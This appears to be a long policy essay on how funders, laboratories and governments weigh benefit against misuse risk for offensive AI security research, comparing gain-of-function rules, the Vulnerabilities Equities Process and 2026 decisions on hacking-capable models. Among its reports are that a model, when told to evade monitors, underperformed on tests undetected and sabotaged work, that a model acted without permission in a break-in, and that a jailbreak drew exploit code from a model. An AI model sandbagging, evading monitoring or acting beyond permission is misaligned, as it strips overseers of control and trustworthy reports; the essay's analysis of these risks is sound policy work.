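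Someone has to decide whether a project favours offence or defence before a defence-first rule can be used to rank it. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2024, offers six factors for making that judgement, each with two dimensions. The questions in the last column apply these factors to a hacking agent.

| Factor | Dimensions | Question about a hacking agent |
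|---|---|---|
| Raw capability | Breadth; depth | How many kinds of system can it attack, and how well? |
| Access and control | Access level; complexity of interaction | Who can use it, and how closely can they direct it? |
| Adaptability | Ease of modification; ease of transferring its knowledge | Can users retrain it or copy its skills into another model? |
| Spread and release | Control of distribution; reach and integration | Can its makers limit copies, and does it run on ordinary machines? |
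| Safeguards | Technical safeguards; monitoring and auditing | Does it refuse unauthorised targets, and would anyone notice abuse? |
| Social and political setting | Geopolitical stability; strength of regulation | Do rival states want it, and do authorities enforce the rules? |

The factors affect one another. For example, open access speeds up a model's spread, and easy modification weakens its safeguards. Some factors are also bottlenecks in the framework. Tight access control can limit both attack and defence, however capable the system is, while strong safeguards mainly limit attack.

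Safeguards therefore shift the balance between attackers and defenders more than access control does, which may only reduce the system's total effect. Selective access is the exception, because a laboratory that gives an agent only to software maintainers limits attackers much more than defenders, as long as the agent doesn't leak.

The paper applies the framework to disinformation, where most factors can help both attackers and defenders. For example, a model with deep medical knowledge can write convincing false health advice, but can also catch subtle errors in it. The paper does not conclude whether such models favour attack or defence. It assigns no scores or weights, and leaves measurable indicators for future research. It suggests mapping the factors as a network and simulating how a change in one affects the others.

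For now, the six factors are a checklist. Several of them concern release and control, so a project's place in a defence-first ranking should change if its release plan changes.

### Forbidding some work

The other three rules allow a large enough benefit to make up for almost any harm, but many people think some acts are wrong regardless of the benefit. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) examines this disagreement by comparing *consequentialist* ethics, which judges an act by its results, with *deontological* ethics, which judges it by duties and rights. The paper presents three invented cases in which the two approaches give opposite answers.

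| Case | Judged by results | Judged by rights |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find a flaw in a medical implant that nobody can patch and nobody will exploit | Keep it secret | Disclose it |
| Thieves publish job applicants' data, which could reveal bias in an AI hiring system | Study the data | Leave it alone |
| A conference reviewer reads a confidential paper about a serious flaw in their employer's product | Warn the employer | Keep the paper confidential |

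In the implant case, news of the flaw would frighten patients, and some might give up a device that adds ten years to their lives. Secrecy produces better results, but it denies patients an informed choice. The stolen data could help many future applicants, but the victims have asked for all copies to be deleted, and using the data anyway would treat them only as a means to help others. The reviewer could protect millions of users by breaking a promise, but peer review would collapse if everyone broke such promises.

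The two approaches often lead to the same conclusion. For example, researchers following either one would tell a manufacturer about a flaw before telling the public. The conclusions differ when the best overall result requires using someone without consent, breaking a promise or withholding information that people have a right to. For offensive AI, the clearest case is an experiment on systems whose owners haven't given permission. An agent released on the systems of 1,000 hospitals might find enough flaws to prevent more harm than it causes, so weighing total benefit against total harm could favour the experiment, but a rule based on rights would forbid it.

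Kohno and colleagues treated rights as absolute to keep the cases simple, though they acknowledge that many philosophers allow a more pressing duty to override a weaker one. They also removed almost all uncertainty, so that in the implant case the chance of an attack is exactly zero. If publication might lead to some attacks, a consequentialist would have to estimate how many, and so would someone concerned with rights, because the people attacked have rights too.

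Absolute prohibitions are hard to apply to offensive research because nearly all the harm is uncertain. A rule against any risk of violating rights would forbid the whole field, because almost any security tool might contribute to an attack on someone. A rule that allows small risks needs a threshold, so it still requires estimates of risk. Kohno and colleagues describe making ethical decisions under uncertainty about attackers as an open challenge.

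In a proposed procedure called *ethics modelling*, researchers list everyone a decision could affect and what each of them has at stake. For each possible decision, they then record the benefits and harms to these people and the rights it would respect or violate. They do this twice, once assuming that attackers appear and once assuming that they don't. A funder could use the result to see when a project whose benefits outweigh its harms overall depends on harming people who never agreed to take part, although the procedure doesn't produce a score.

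Kohno and colleagues warn against choosing an outcome first and then looking for an ethical theory that justifies it. A funder could easily do this with ranking rules, by adding up benefits to support a favourite project and invoking rights to oppose a rival. The funder should fix the rule, like the goals, before seeing the proposals, and accept that following it will sometimes mean rejecting a project they favour.

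### What a prohibition can achieve

A funder can also forbid work because of its consequences. Kohno and colleagues describe *rule utilitarianism*, which favours following the rules that produce the best results over many cases, even if breaking one would sometimes do better. The infusion-pump project is a good candidate for a rule against funding. Suppose hospitals would fix 5% of the flaws in time and attackers would find 2% without help. The project's expected benefit would then equal its expected harm at a leak probability of about 0.1%. No laboratory can show that its leak risk is that low, so refusing outright is safer than relying on an optimistic estimate.

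Sandberg reviews earlier technology bans and finds that they tend to succeed when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can enforce the ban. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 before anyone had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. Bans tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and have strong reasons to do so. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, but the algorithms and code were too easy to copy.

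Hacking agents are more like encryption. Criminals have strong reasons to want them, many developers can build scaffolds, and copies spread quickly. Training the most capable models still requires large data centres, which are easier to control, but those models also do a lot of ordinary work that nobody wants to ban.

A badly chosen ban could also stop researchers and companies more than criminals, who, Sandberg notes, respond less to bans. Decades of drug prohibition seem to have greatly reduced scientific research on the drugs while their use remained widespread. A general ban on hacking agents might similarly end university research and leave criminal groups with the tools they already have.

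Prohibitions are more promising when they apply to specific acts that a funder or laboratory controls, such as testing an agent on other people's systems without permission or publishing exploits for medical equipment that nobody can patch. These prohibitions would not affect most proposals, so the funder would still have to rank them.

For those, experts could estimate the quantities in the sum instead of voting on a project's overall importance. Suppose two experts both think a project would do more harm than good, and both expect attackers to find 10% of the flaws anyway. One expects owners to fix only 14% of the flaws and puts the chance of a leak at 5%. The other expects owners to fix half but puts the chance of a leak at 20%. On an importance scale, both might give the project a 1. From their separate estimates, the funder would learn that paying for more maintainers could satisfy the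 first expert, while the second would want better security at the laboratory.

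## What happened when biology and intelligence agencies weighed such work?

US health and security agencies have spent years making similar decisions about other dangerous knowledge. The health agencies decide whether to fund experiments that could make a germ more dangerous, and the security agencies decide whether to report a software flaw or keep it for spying. Between them, they have tried probability estimates, expert panels, votes and bans.

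### Flu that spread between ferrets

*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism a new or stronger property. Much of it is harmless, as when vaccine makers adapt flu strains to grow well in eggs. The controversy is about experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen deadlier or more contagious.

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to know which mutations could change that so that health officials could watch for them in birds, but anyone planning to start a pandemic could use the same information.

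The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, first asked both teams to leave out the details. It changed its mind in March 2012 after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared in full that year. Flu researchers had meanwhile stopped this work voluntarily, and they resumed it in January 2013. A month later, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the government published new policies for work on H5N1 and certain other pathogens and toxins.

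In 2014 staff at a federal laboratory sent out a flu sample without realising that it also contained H5N1, and other laboratories mishandled anthrax and smallpox. The National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) traces the government's response to such incidents. On 17 October 2014 the government stopped funding experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous to mammals, and asked for an assessment of the risks and benefits.

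### What Gryphon could calculate

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, hired Gryphon Scientific, a policy analysis firm in Maryland, to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. The contract was worth $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016), the firm's lead investigator, described an eight-month study of modified flu viruses and coronaviruses. Gryphon assessed the risk of accidents quantitatively, the risk of deliberate misuse partly quantitatively, and the benefits separately.

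For accidents, the reasoning follows a chain of events:

1. A worker catches the virus, or it gets out of the laboratory some other way.
2. The infection starts an outbreak that local health officials fail to stop.
3. The virus spreads around the world and kills some number of people.

Multiplying the two probabilities by the number of deaths gives the expected loss, as in the calculation for software flaws. But Gryphon set out to measure how much the risk changes when a laboratory works with a modified virus instead of the natural one.

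A comparison is easier because it doesn't require knowing how often accidents happen. Suppose one infection in 100 with the natural strain would start a pandemic, and one in 20 with the modified strain. If the two pandemics would be equally deadly and accidents are equally common with both strains, the modified strain is five times as dangerous at any accident rate.

A funder does need to know the absolute risk, however, to decide whether the experiment is worth doing. A fivefold increase may be acceptable if the starting risk is negligible, but probably isn't if that risk is already serious. Gryphon couldn't supply a reliable absolute figure because laboratories had kept such poor records of human error.

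In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk of a laboratory accident starting a pandemic. US records showed about two infections for every 1,000 years of work in a high-security laboratory, and outbreak models gave a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic. Multiplying these gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier replied that vaccinated staff, breathing equipment and other precautions made his own laboratory far safer, and his figures implied that such an accident would be expected only once in billions of years.

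Both sides used the same kind of multiplication. They disagreed mainly about whether the average record of other laboratories is evidence about an unusually careful one, which better arithmetic can't settle. Anyone estimating the chance that an AI laboratory will leak a hacking agent faces the same question, with fewer years of records.

The risk of misuse was even harder to quantify than the risk of accidents, because accident rates can't show how likely someone is to steal a virus. NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* lists two tasks for assessing benefits: identifying what the studies could achieve and comparing that with what other methods could achieve. The second task estimates the studies' counterfactual effect. Lipsitch thought that safer research, such as work on single flu proteins, could provide most of the useful knowledge. Defenders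 of gain-of-function studies replied that only an experiment with a whole virus can show whether it will spread between mammals.

Gryphon described the benefits but did not quantify them. The government therefore had a ratio for accidents, graded judgements for misuse and a description of the benefits, which it couldn't subtract from one another.

The study was still useful for sorting experiments by risk. According to the National Academies, the microbiologist David Relman had asked for more precision about which experiments were most concerning. In 2016 NSABB concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies were risky enough to need extra oversight.

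### From case-by-case review to a ban

The government lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual proposals. If NIH expected a project to create or use an enhanced pathogen that might cause a pandemic, it had to send the proposal to a panel at the US health department. The panel asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work as well.

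These are sensible questions, but NIH chose which of its own proposals to refer to the panel, which saw only a handful in its first years. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained in 2019 that the government had approved experiments without publishing its reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders could not tell whether the panel had weighed the risks well.

The COVID-19 pandemic and concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan led to a wider policy in May 2024. The policy put more studies under special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave it an A minus for being clearer than the old guidance. But he was disappointed that the public would still get little detail about risky projects, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) wrote in *The New York Times*.

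On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other researchers feared that its vague wording would stop low-risk studies with high potential benefits. The order called for the new policy within 120 days, but it took more than 14 months.

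The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for work that meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. The outcomes are:

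- making an organism's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from reversed versions of life's molecules
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other protection, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more contagious or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
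- recreating an extinct or eradicated organism

Work that *might* produce such an outcome can go ahead only after a new independent body has checked that it falls outside the ban. The researchers and their institution must first write a full assessment of risks and benefits, but even a large benefit doesn't make banned work permissible.

A footnote to the definition calls for assessors to weigh possible medical benefits against the negative consequences. A project could therefore escape the ban because its benefits make the consequences seem acceptable, which brings back the balancing that the ban was supposed to replace. The policy doesn't specify how much benefit is enough. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch's view that the ways of applying the policy could "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

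The penalties push researchers towards the restrictive reading. Anyone who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute from 虎嗅网, says the immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy aims to chill all research on infectious disease. It also says 40 projects have been on hold since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. But scientists who study how drugs work often grow resistant bacteria, and the third outcome, read literally, covers that.

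The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that shutting down such broad categories of research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead. That would reduce accidents but wouldn't help against someone misusing published results.

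The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to send research institutions guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until both are in place. The ban applies only to federally funded research. Institutions that receive federal funds must also report their privately funded work of this kind, but stopping that work would take further action, possibly a new law.

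### Report the flaw or keep it

The *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (VEP) is the procedure by which US agencies decide whether to report a zero-day they know about or keep it secret. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision. The software's maker can repair the flaw for everyone if the government reports it. Keeping it secret lets spies, police or soldiers use it to break into a target's computer, but leaves everyone else who runs the software exposed.

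The government created the VEP in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014, when researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. Bloomberg reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had known about the flaw for years. The government denied this and revealed the VEP to show that it leaned towards disclosing flaws. But Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* found that the agencies had not followed the procedure between 2010 and 2013. Only the NSA had reviewed the flaws it knew about, and only internally.

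Events in 2017 made the danger of keeping flaws secret much clearer. Someone had obtained a collection of NSA hacking tools, one of which used a flaw in Windows. Microsoft released a patch in March, and the tools appeared online in April. In May a worm called WannaCry used the flaw to lock hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. Many owners still hadn't installed the patch.

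The White House published a revised charter that November. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* attributed the release to criticism over attacks of this kind and to calls for transparency. The charter favours disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. It groups the considerations under four headings.

| Interest | Typical questions |
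|---|---|
| Defence | How widely do people use the product? Will others find the flaw? How much damage could they do, and can the maker fix it? |
| Intelligence, policing and military operations | How valuable is the flaw, and could agencies get the same result another way? |
| Business | What would happen to the government's relations with companies if they learned that it had known? |
| International partnerships | What would happen to its relations with other countries? |

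These are good questions, and the one about whether others will find the flaw concerns the rediscovery rate. But the charter assigns them no weights. Katie Moussouris, who used to lead security strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists. Even a software maker struggles to judge the danger, because it may not know which medical devices or bank machines contain its code.

The agency that holds a flaw submits it with a recommendation. Other agencies have five days to state their interests, and if they can't agree, a board votes. The board includes agencies that may want to use flaws (the CIA, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the Justice Department) as well as the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and State. If the board votes to keep a flaw, it reviews the decision a year later. If criminals or a foreign state start to exploit the flaw, the board has one business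 day to reconsider.

Besides telling the maker about the flaw or telling nobody, the board can warn selected organisations or limit how agencies use it. These middle options resemble giving only selected users access to a hacking agent.

The board never reviews flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or gets from a foreign government under a similar arrangement, because the VEP doesn't apply to them. A seller who wants to offer the same flaw to other customers will insist on such an agreement, so the exemption covers some of the flaws that others are most likely to have already.

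### Thirty-nine flaws and no total

Officials used to say that the government disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed. The first published count is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's single-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which reports 39 disclosed flaws for the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws the board had kept secret in earlier years.

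The page doesn't give the number of flaws the agencies kept, so readers can't use it to confirm the 90% figure. If the 29 new disclosures were 90% of the new submissions, the agencies kept about three flaws, but if they were half, the agencies kept 29. Even an accurate percentage would count all flaws equally, so an agency could reach 90% by disclosing nine minor flaws and keeping one that gives access to every iPhone.

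No one knows how many of the 39 flaws were patched either, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. This is a strange gap in a process meant to decide whether fixing a flaw is worth more than keeping it secret. It would also be useful to know the reasons for the ten reversals. If the board disclosed those flaws because other people had begun to exploit them, the cases would be rare evidence about how often outsiders find flaws that a government is hiding.

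The most common criticism is that agencies that want to use software flaws help decide whether to disclose them. The NSA searches for flaws, uses them and also runs the secretariat. Private companies have no seat on the board, according to *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, although they write the software and have to repair it. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden complained to Zero Day that the public can't see how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones. The charter doesn't provide that information, although New America's Open Technology Institute welcomed its publication in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017).

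Removing intelligence officials from the board wouldn't solve the problem, because the remaining members would have to guess what the country gives up by disclosing a flaw. A more worrying weakness is that a president can shift the balance between disclosing and keeping flaws without a new law, since Congress requires only the reporting. Jason Healey of Columbia University told Zero Day that the default could easily become keeping flaws unless there is a reason to disclose them.

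### How AI research differs

A hacking agent has something in common with both precedents, but the differences affect which of their methods would work.

| | Modified pathogen | Secret software flaw | Hacking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes to copy and use | The genetic sequence copies easily, but using it takes a laboratory and skill | A description or a short program is enough | Code and weights copy easily, and rented computers can run them |
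| Whether a fix exists | Perhaps a vaccine or drug, after months or years | Usually a patch | A patch for each flaw it finds, but nothing that disables every copy |
| How fast the facts change | Usually over years | Over years in older data, faster since 2026 | Within weeks of a new model |
| Who assesses it | A federal body that the funding agencies set up | Agencies that include likely users | Often the developer |

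The 2026 biology policy relies on laboratory work being difficult. It exempts purely computational research, even when a program designs a new pathogen, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. The rules apply once someone plans to make the organism. For now, the White House will only have a group monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

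Copying that division would be a mistake in cyber security, because running the program is the attack and no later laboratory stage exists where it could be stopped. Any control has to come before the agent is released, while the developer still has the only copy. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) argues that freely available models and the software around them are already approaching the ability of closed ones, which limits what such control can achieve.

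When no fix exists, it matters whether a decision can be undone. NIH could end a funding pause, and the VEP board can disclose a flaw that it kept secret the year before, but nobody can take back a published virus sequence or a published agent. That favours withholding a result at first, provided that somebody has to reconsider by a fixed date. Withholding can still delay useful research, as the stalled tuberculosis projects show, and it can fail to keep something secret, as it did with the NSA's tools.

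The VEP's annual review suits flaws that stay hidden for years, as those in RAND's collection did, but it is too slow for flaws that any new model might find. Pathogen policy is even slower. Wolinetz (2024) told the US Senate that policy seldom moves as quickly as science and that oversight needs to be flexible. Even the new review body's target of 90 days per project is nearly four times the gap between Claude Mythos Preview and its first rival. The VEP's one-day rule is a better precedent because it is triggered by an event rather than a date. A laboratory that restricts an AI agent could likewise review the restriction whenever a public model matches the agent on the same test.

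The number of flaws is a separate obstacle. The VEP disclosed 39 in a year, while Anthropic reported more than 5,000 in about seven months. No board can debate that many, so reviewers would have to vote only on unusual cases, such as flaws in equipment that nobody can patch, and send the rest straight to maintainers. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a growing tension between attack and defence as AI finds more flaws in both the United States and China. A government that keeps a flaw secret now has more reason to expect that a rival will find it too.

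Neither precedent had a fully independent assessor. NIH paid for Gryphon's study of research that NIH funded, and the NSA helps judge the software flaws it finds. Some scholars have suggested making laboratories buy liability insurance, so that a company with its own money at stake would estimate the risk. Like Gryphon, an insurer would lack accident records, but it could require laboratories to start keeping them.

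In both biology and intelligence, the people with the most to gain also decided what the reviewers would see. NIH chose which proposals to refer, and agencies could buy software flaws on terms that exempted the flaws from review. The 2026 pathogen policy partly addresses this problem. Each year, the review body may audit a random sample of up to a quarter of the projects that researchers have declared harmless. Random audits would also work for AI research, because they don't depend on how a result spreads or whether a fix exists. A funder could have outsiders test a random sample of the models and tools whose makers said they had no offensive use, and publish how many could be used for hacking.

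## How do laboratories, funders and governments choose today?

AI laboratories and governments made several decisions in 2026 that weighed societal benefit against misuse risk, and published enough about some of them to show what they considered. Almost all of these decisions were about who could use a finished model. Laboratories seldom announce that they have rejected a project, so outsiders learn little about how they choose what to work on.

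### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI ties its decisions to levels of capability. Under its current rules, a model reaches the highest level for cyber security, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help.
2. Given only a general goal, it can devise new kinds of attack on hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

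The first condition requires breadth, so breaking into a single browser would not be enough. A model could meet the second condition without finding new flaws, for example by combining known weaknesses in a way nobody had tried.

When OpenAI began to suspect that GPT-6 Astra might reach this level, it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards against people misusing the model and against the model acting without permission. A model can act without permission before it has any customers, as the break-in at Hugging Face had shown. The two-week training pause after that incident included part of Astra's training. One large run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some experimental runs were still on hold when the company announced Astra's rating on 1 September.

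OpenAI's pause is a rare public example of a laboratory stopping work of this kind. But it followed an accident, and OpenAI restarted the large run after meeting new security requirements. The announcement does not estimate the value of the training or the losses caused by the delay.

Astra came out two days after the announcement. The public version refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI first offered the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at first than it wanted, and to interrupt some legitimate defensive work.

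OpenAI describes helping defenders as a central part of its approach, which explains the special access. But it used a different test to decide whether to release the model, which was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". A model that could help hospitals repair their equipment would have to pass the same test as an equally capable model that was useless to defenders.

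Leaving out benefits has one advantage, because a company allowed to weigh benefits against risks would always find large benefits in its own product. The temptation to do so was strong in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to sell shares to the public soon, possibly in record-breaking offerings.

Even with a threshold, somebody has to judge what counts as sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning revealed less to the company's monitors than its predecessor's had. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being noticed, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because it broke security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol when nobody was encouraging it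 to. That may have been the right decision, but the two conditions for Critical don't specify how much good behaviour is enough to make up for weaker monitoring.

### Why Mythos Preview went to selected defenders

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April. Riegler and colleagues recount that the company described Claude Mythos Preview as able to find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to, and that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. The ability that made the model dangerous to release publicly also made it valuable to the people who maintain those systems. Giving it to selected partners let them start repairs before criminals had anything comparable. A rule based on danger alone would have kept the model inside the company, so the expected benefit to defenders influenced the decision.

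In June Anthropic released two products based on the same model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the public version, Claude Fable 5, automatically passed risky requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers who already had access to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company traded benefit against risk in the public version. Smaller AI systems called *classifiers* check each request and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless as well, and made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but it wanted the public to have the model's other abilities. The post gives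 no figures for how much legitimate work the margin stops or how many attacks it might prevent.

### Matching the model to the defender

Policy researchers call this strategy *differential access*. A developer decides who can use an AI system's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. The strategy has three main options, which developers can combine.

| Option | Who can use the abilities | When it fits | Main drawback |
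|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Everyone, or as many defenders as the developer can persuade | The risk is low, or open models can already do the same | Criminals can use them too |
| Manage access | Users whose identity the developer has checked, with limits on what each can do | The risk is medium or somewhat higher | It is complicated to run, and fewer defenders take part |
| Deny by default | A few carefully vetted defenders under constant monitoring | The risk is highest | Most defenders get nothing |

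The developer first tests what the model can do and sets a goal, such as fixing widely used open-source software. It then assesses possible users on their maturity (how well they could use the system without letting it leak) and their criticality (how much everyone else depends on them).

This produces three types of defender. *Keystone defenders* rate highly on both qualities, as a major software supplier would. *Low-maturity critical actors* are essential but poorly equipped, like a water company with no security staff. *Lower-criticality force multipliers* are less essential themselves but can improve security for many others, as a skilled independent researcher might.

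Mythos Preview's launch was close to "deny by default", while OpenAI's plan for Astra looks more like "manage access". Anthropic began mostly with keystone defenders, the easiest group to justify. Hospitals and water companies need help more, but they are also more likely to mishandle a dangerous agent. One proposal is for the model's owner to keep the agent and use it to attack other organisations' systems at their request. A hospital would then receive a list of its weaknesses without holding the agent, but it would still need people to fix them.

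Unlike a capability threshold, differential access takes account of the harm done by withholding a model from defenders. If a developer refuses everyone, criminals can still steal a model or use one that anyone can download, while defenders go without. But under differential access the developer decides which risks are "medium" and which defenders matter, and it may also be selling to those defenders.

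### The June directive

Until June 2026, the US government left these decisions to the companies. An executive order on 2 June set up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government their models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the system included classified tests that the National Security Agency ran.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad, to restrict two models already in use. It ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic could not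 reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models running.

The concern was a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor, known flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws. Several less capable models also found them, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

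If those tests are right, keeping Fable 5 available would have given attackers almost nothing new through this technique. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot to lose from the ban. Officials may also have worried about what an improved version of the jailbreak could do.

The Commerce Department lifted the export controls in two stages. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which suggests that officials gave some weight to its value for defence.

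On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards, and Anthropic said the center agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

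Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" as his reason for lifting the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That evaluation covers only danger. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticised the government for refusing to admit that the models might improve security, and asked what the shutdown had achieved. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many repairs the shutdown delayed.

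### How serious is a jailbreak?

The two sides disagreed so sharply in part because they had no shared way to measure a jailbreak. An experiment by Riegler and colleagues shows how misleading a simple count of successes can be. They used five copies of a very small model to attack two older commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each received 225 requests for explosives instructions, a phishing email or help with hacking.

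A language model judged the answers and counted 40% of the attacks on Claude as successful. One of the researchers then read all those answers and found nothing that would help someone do harm. The judge had often mistaken a neatly structured refusal for cooperation. The same check lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o only from 61% to 46%. One person's reading is weak evidence for the exact figures, but three automated graders using a published scoring guide also found much less harmful material from Claude than from GPT-4o.

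After the June episode, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak from 0 to 4 on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone learn the technique?

The draft scale that Riegler and colleagues describe gives a finding a score of zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, so the score accounts for the finding's counterfactual effect. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the Amazon finding would have scored zero. The scale could have prevented an overreaction, but like OpenAI's threshold it measures only the danger, so it can't show whether a serious jailbreak justifies cutting off defenders' access.

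### Keeping an attack on cryptography secret

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, so other cryptographers could learn from the details at little risk.

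The next findings were more dangerous. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

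These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so correcting a few lines of code won't remove them. Users have to move to different standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies had planned to move in several years' time, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. The 90 days that maintainers usually get to repair a software flaw would be far too short for a change this large.

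The companies did publish reasons for doing the research. They said that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and that cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, which supports her view whether or not the weaknesses were the same.

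None of this shows how long the secrecy should last or how much to disclose in the meantime. A bank that doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't easily decide which of its systems to move first. Partial information also caused trouble. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their statements.

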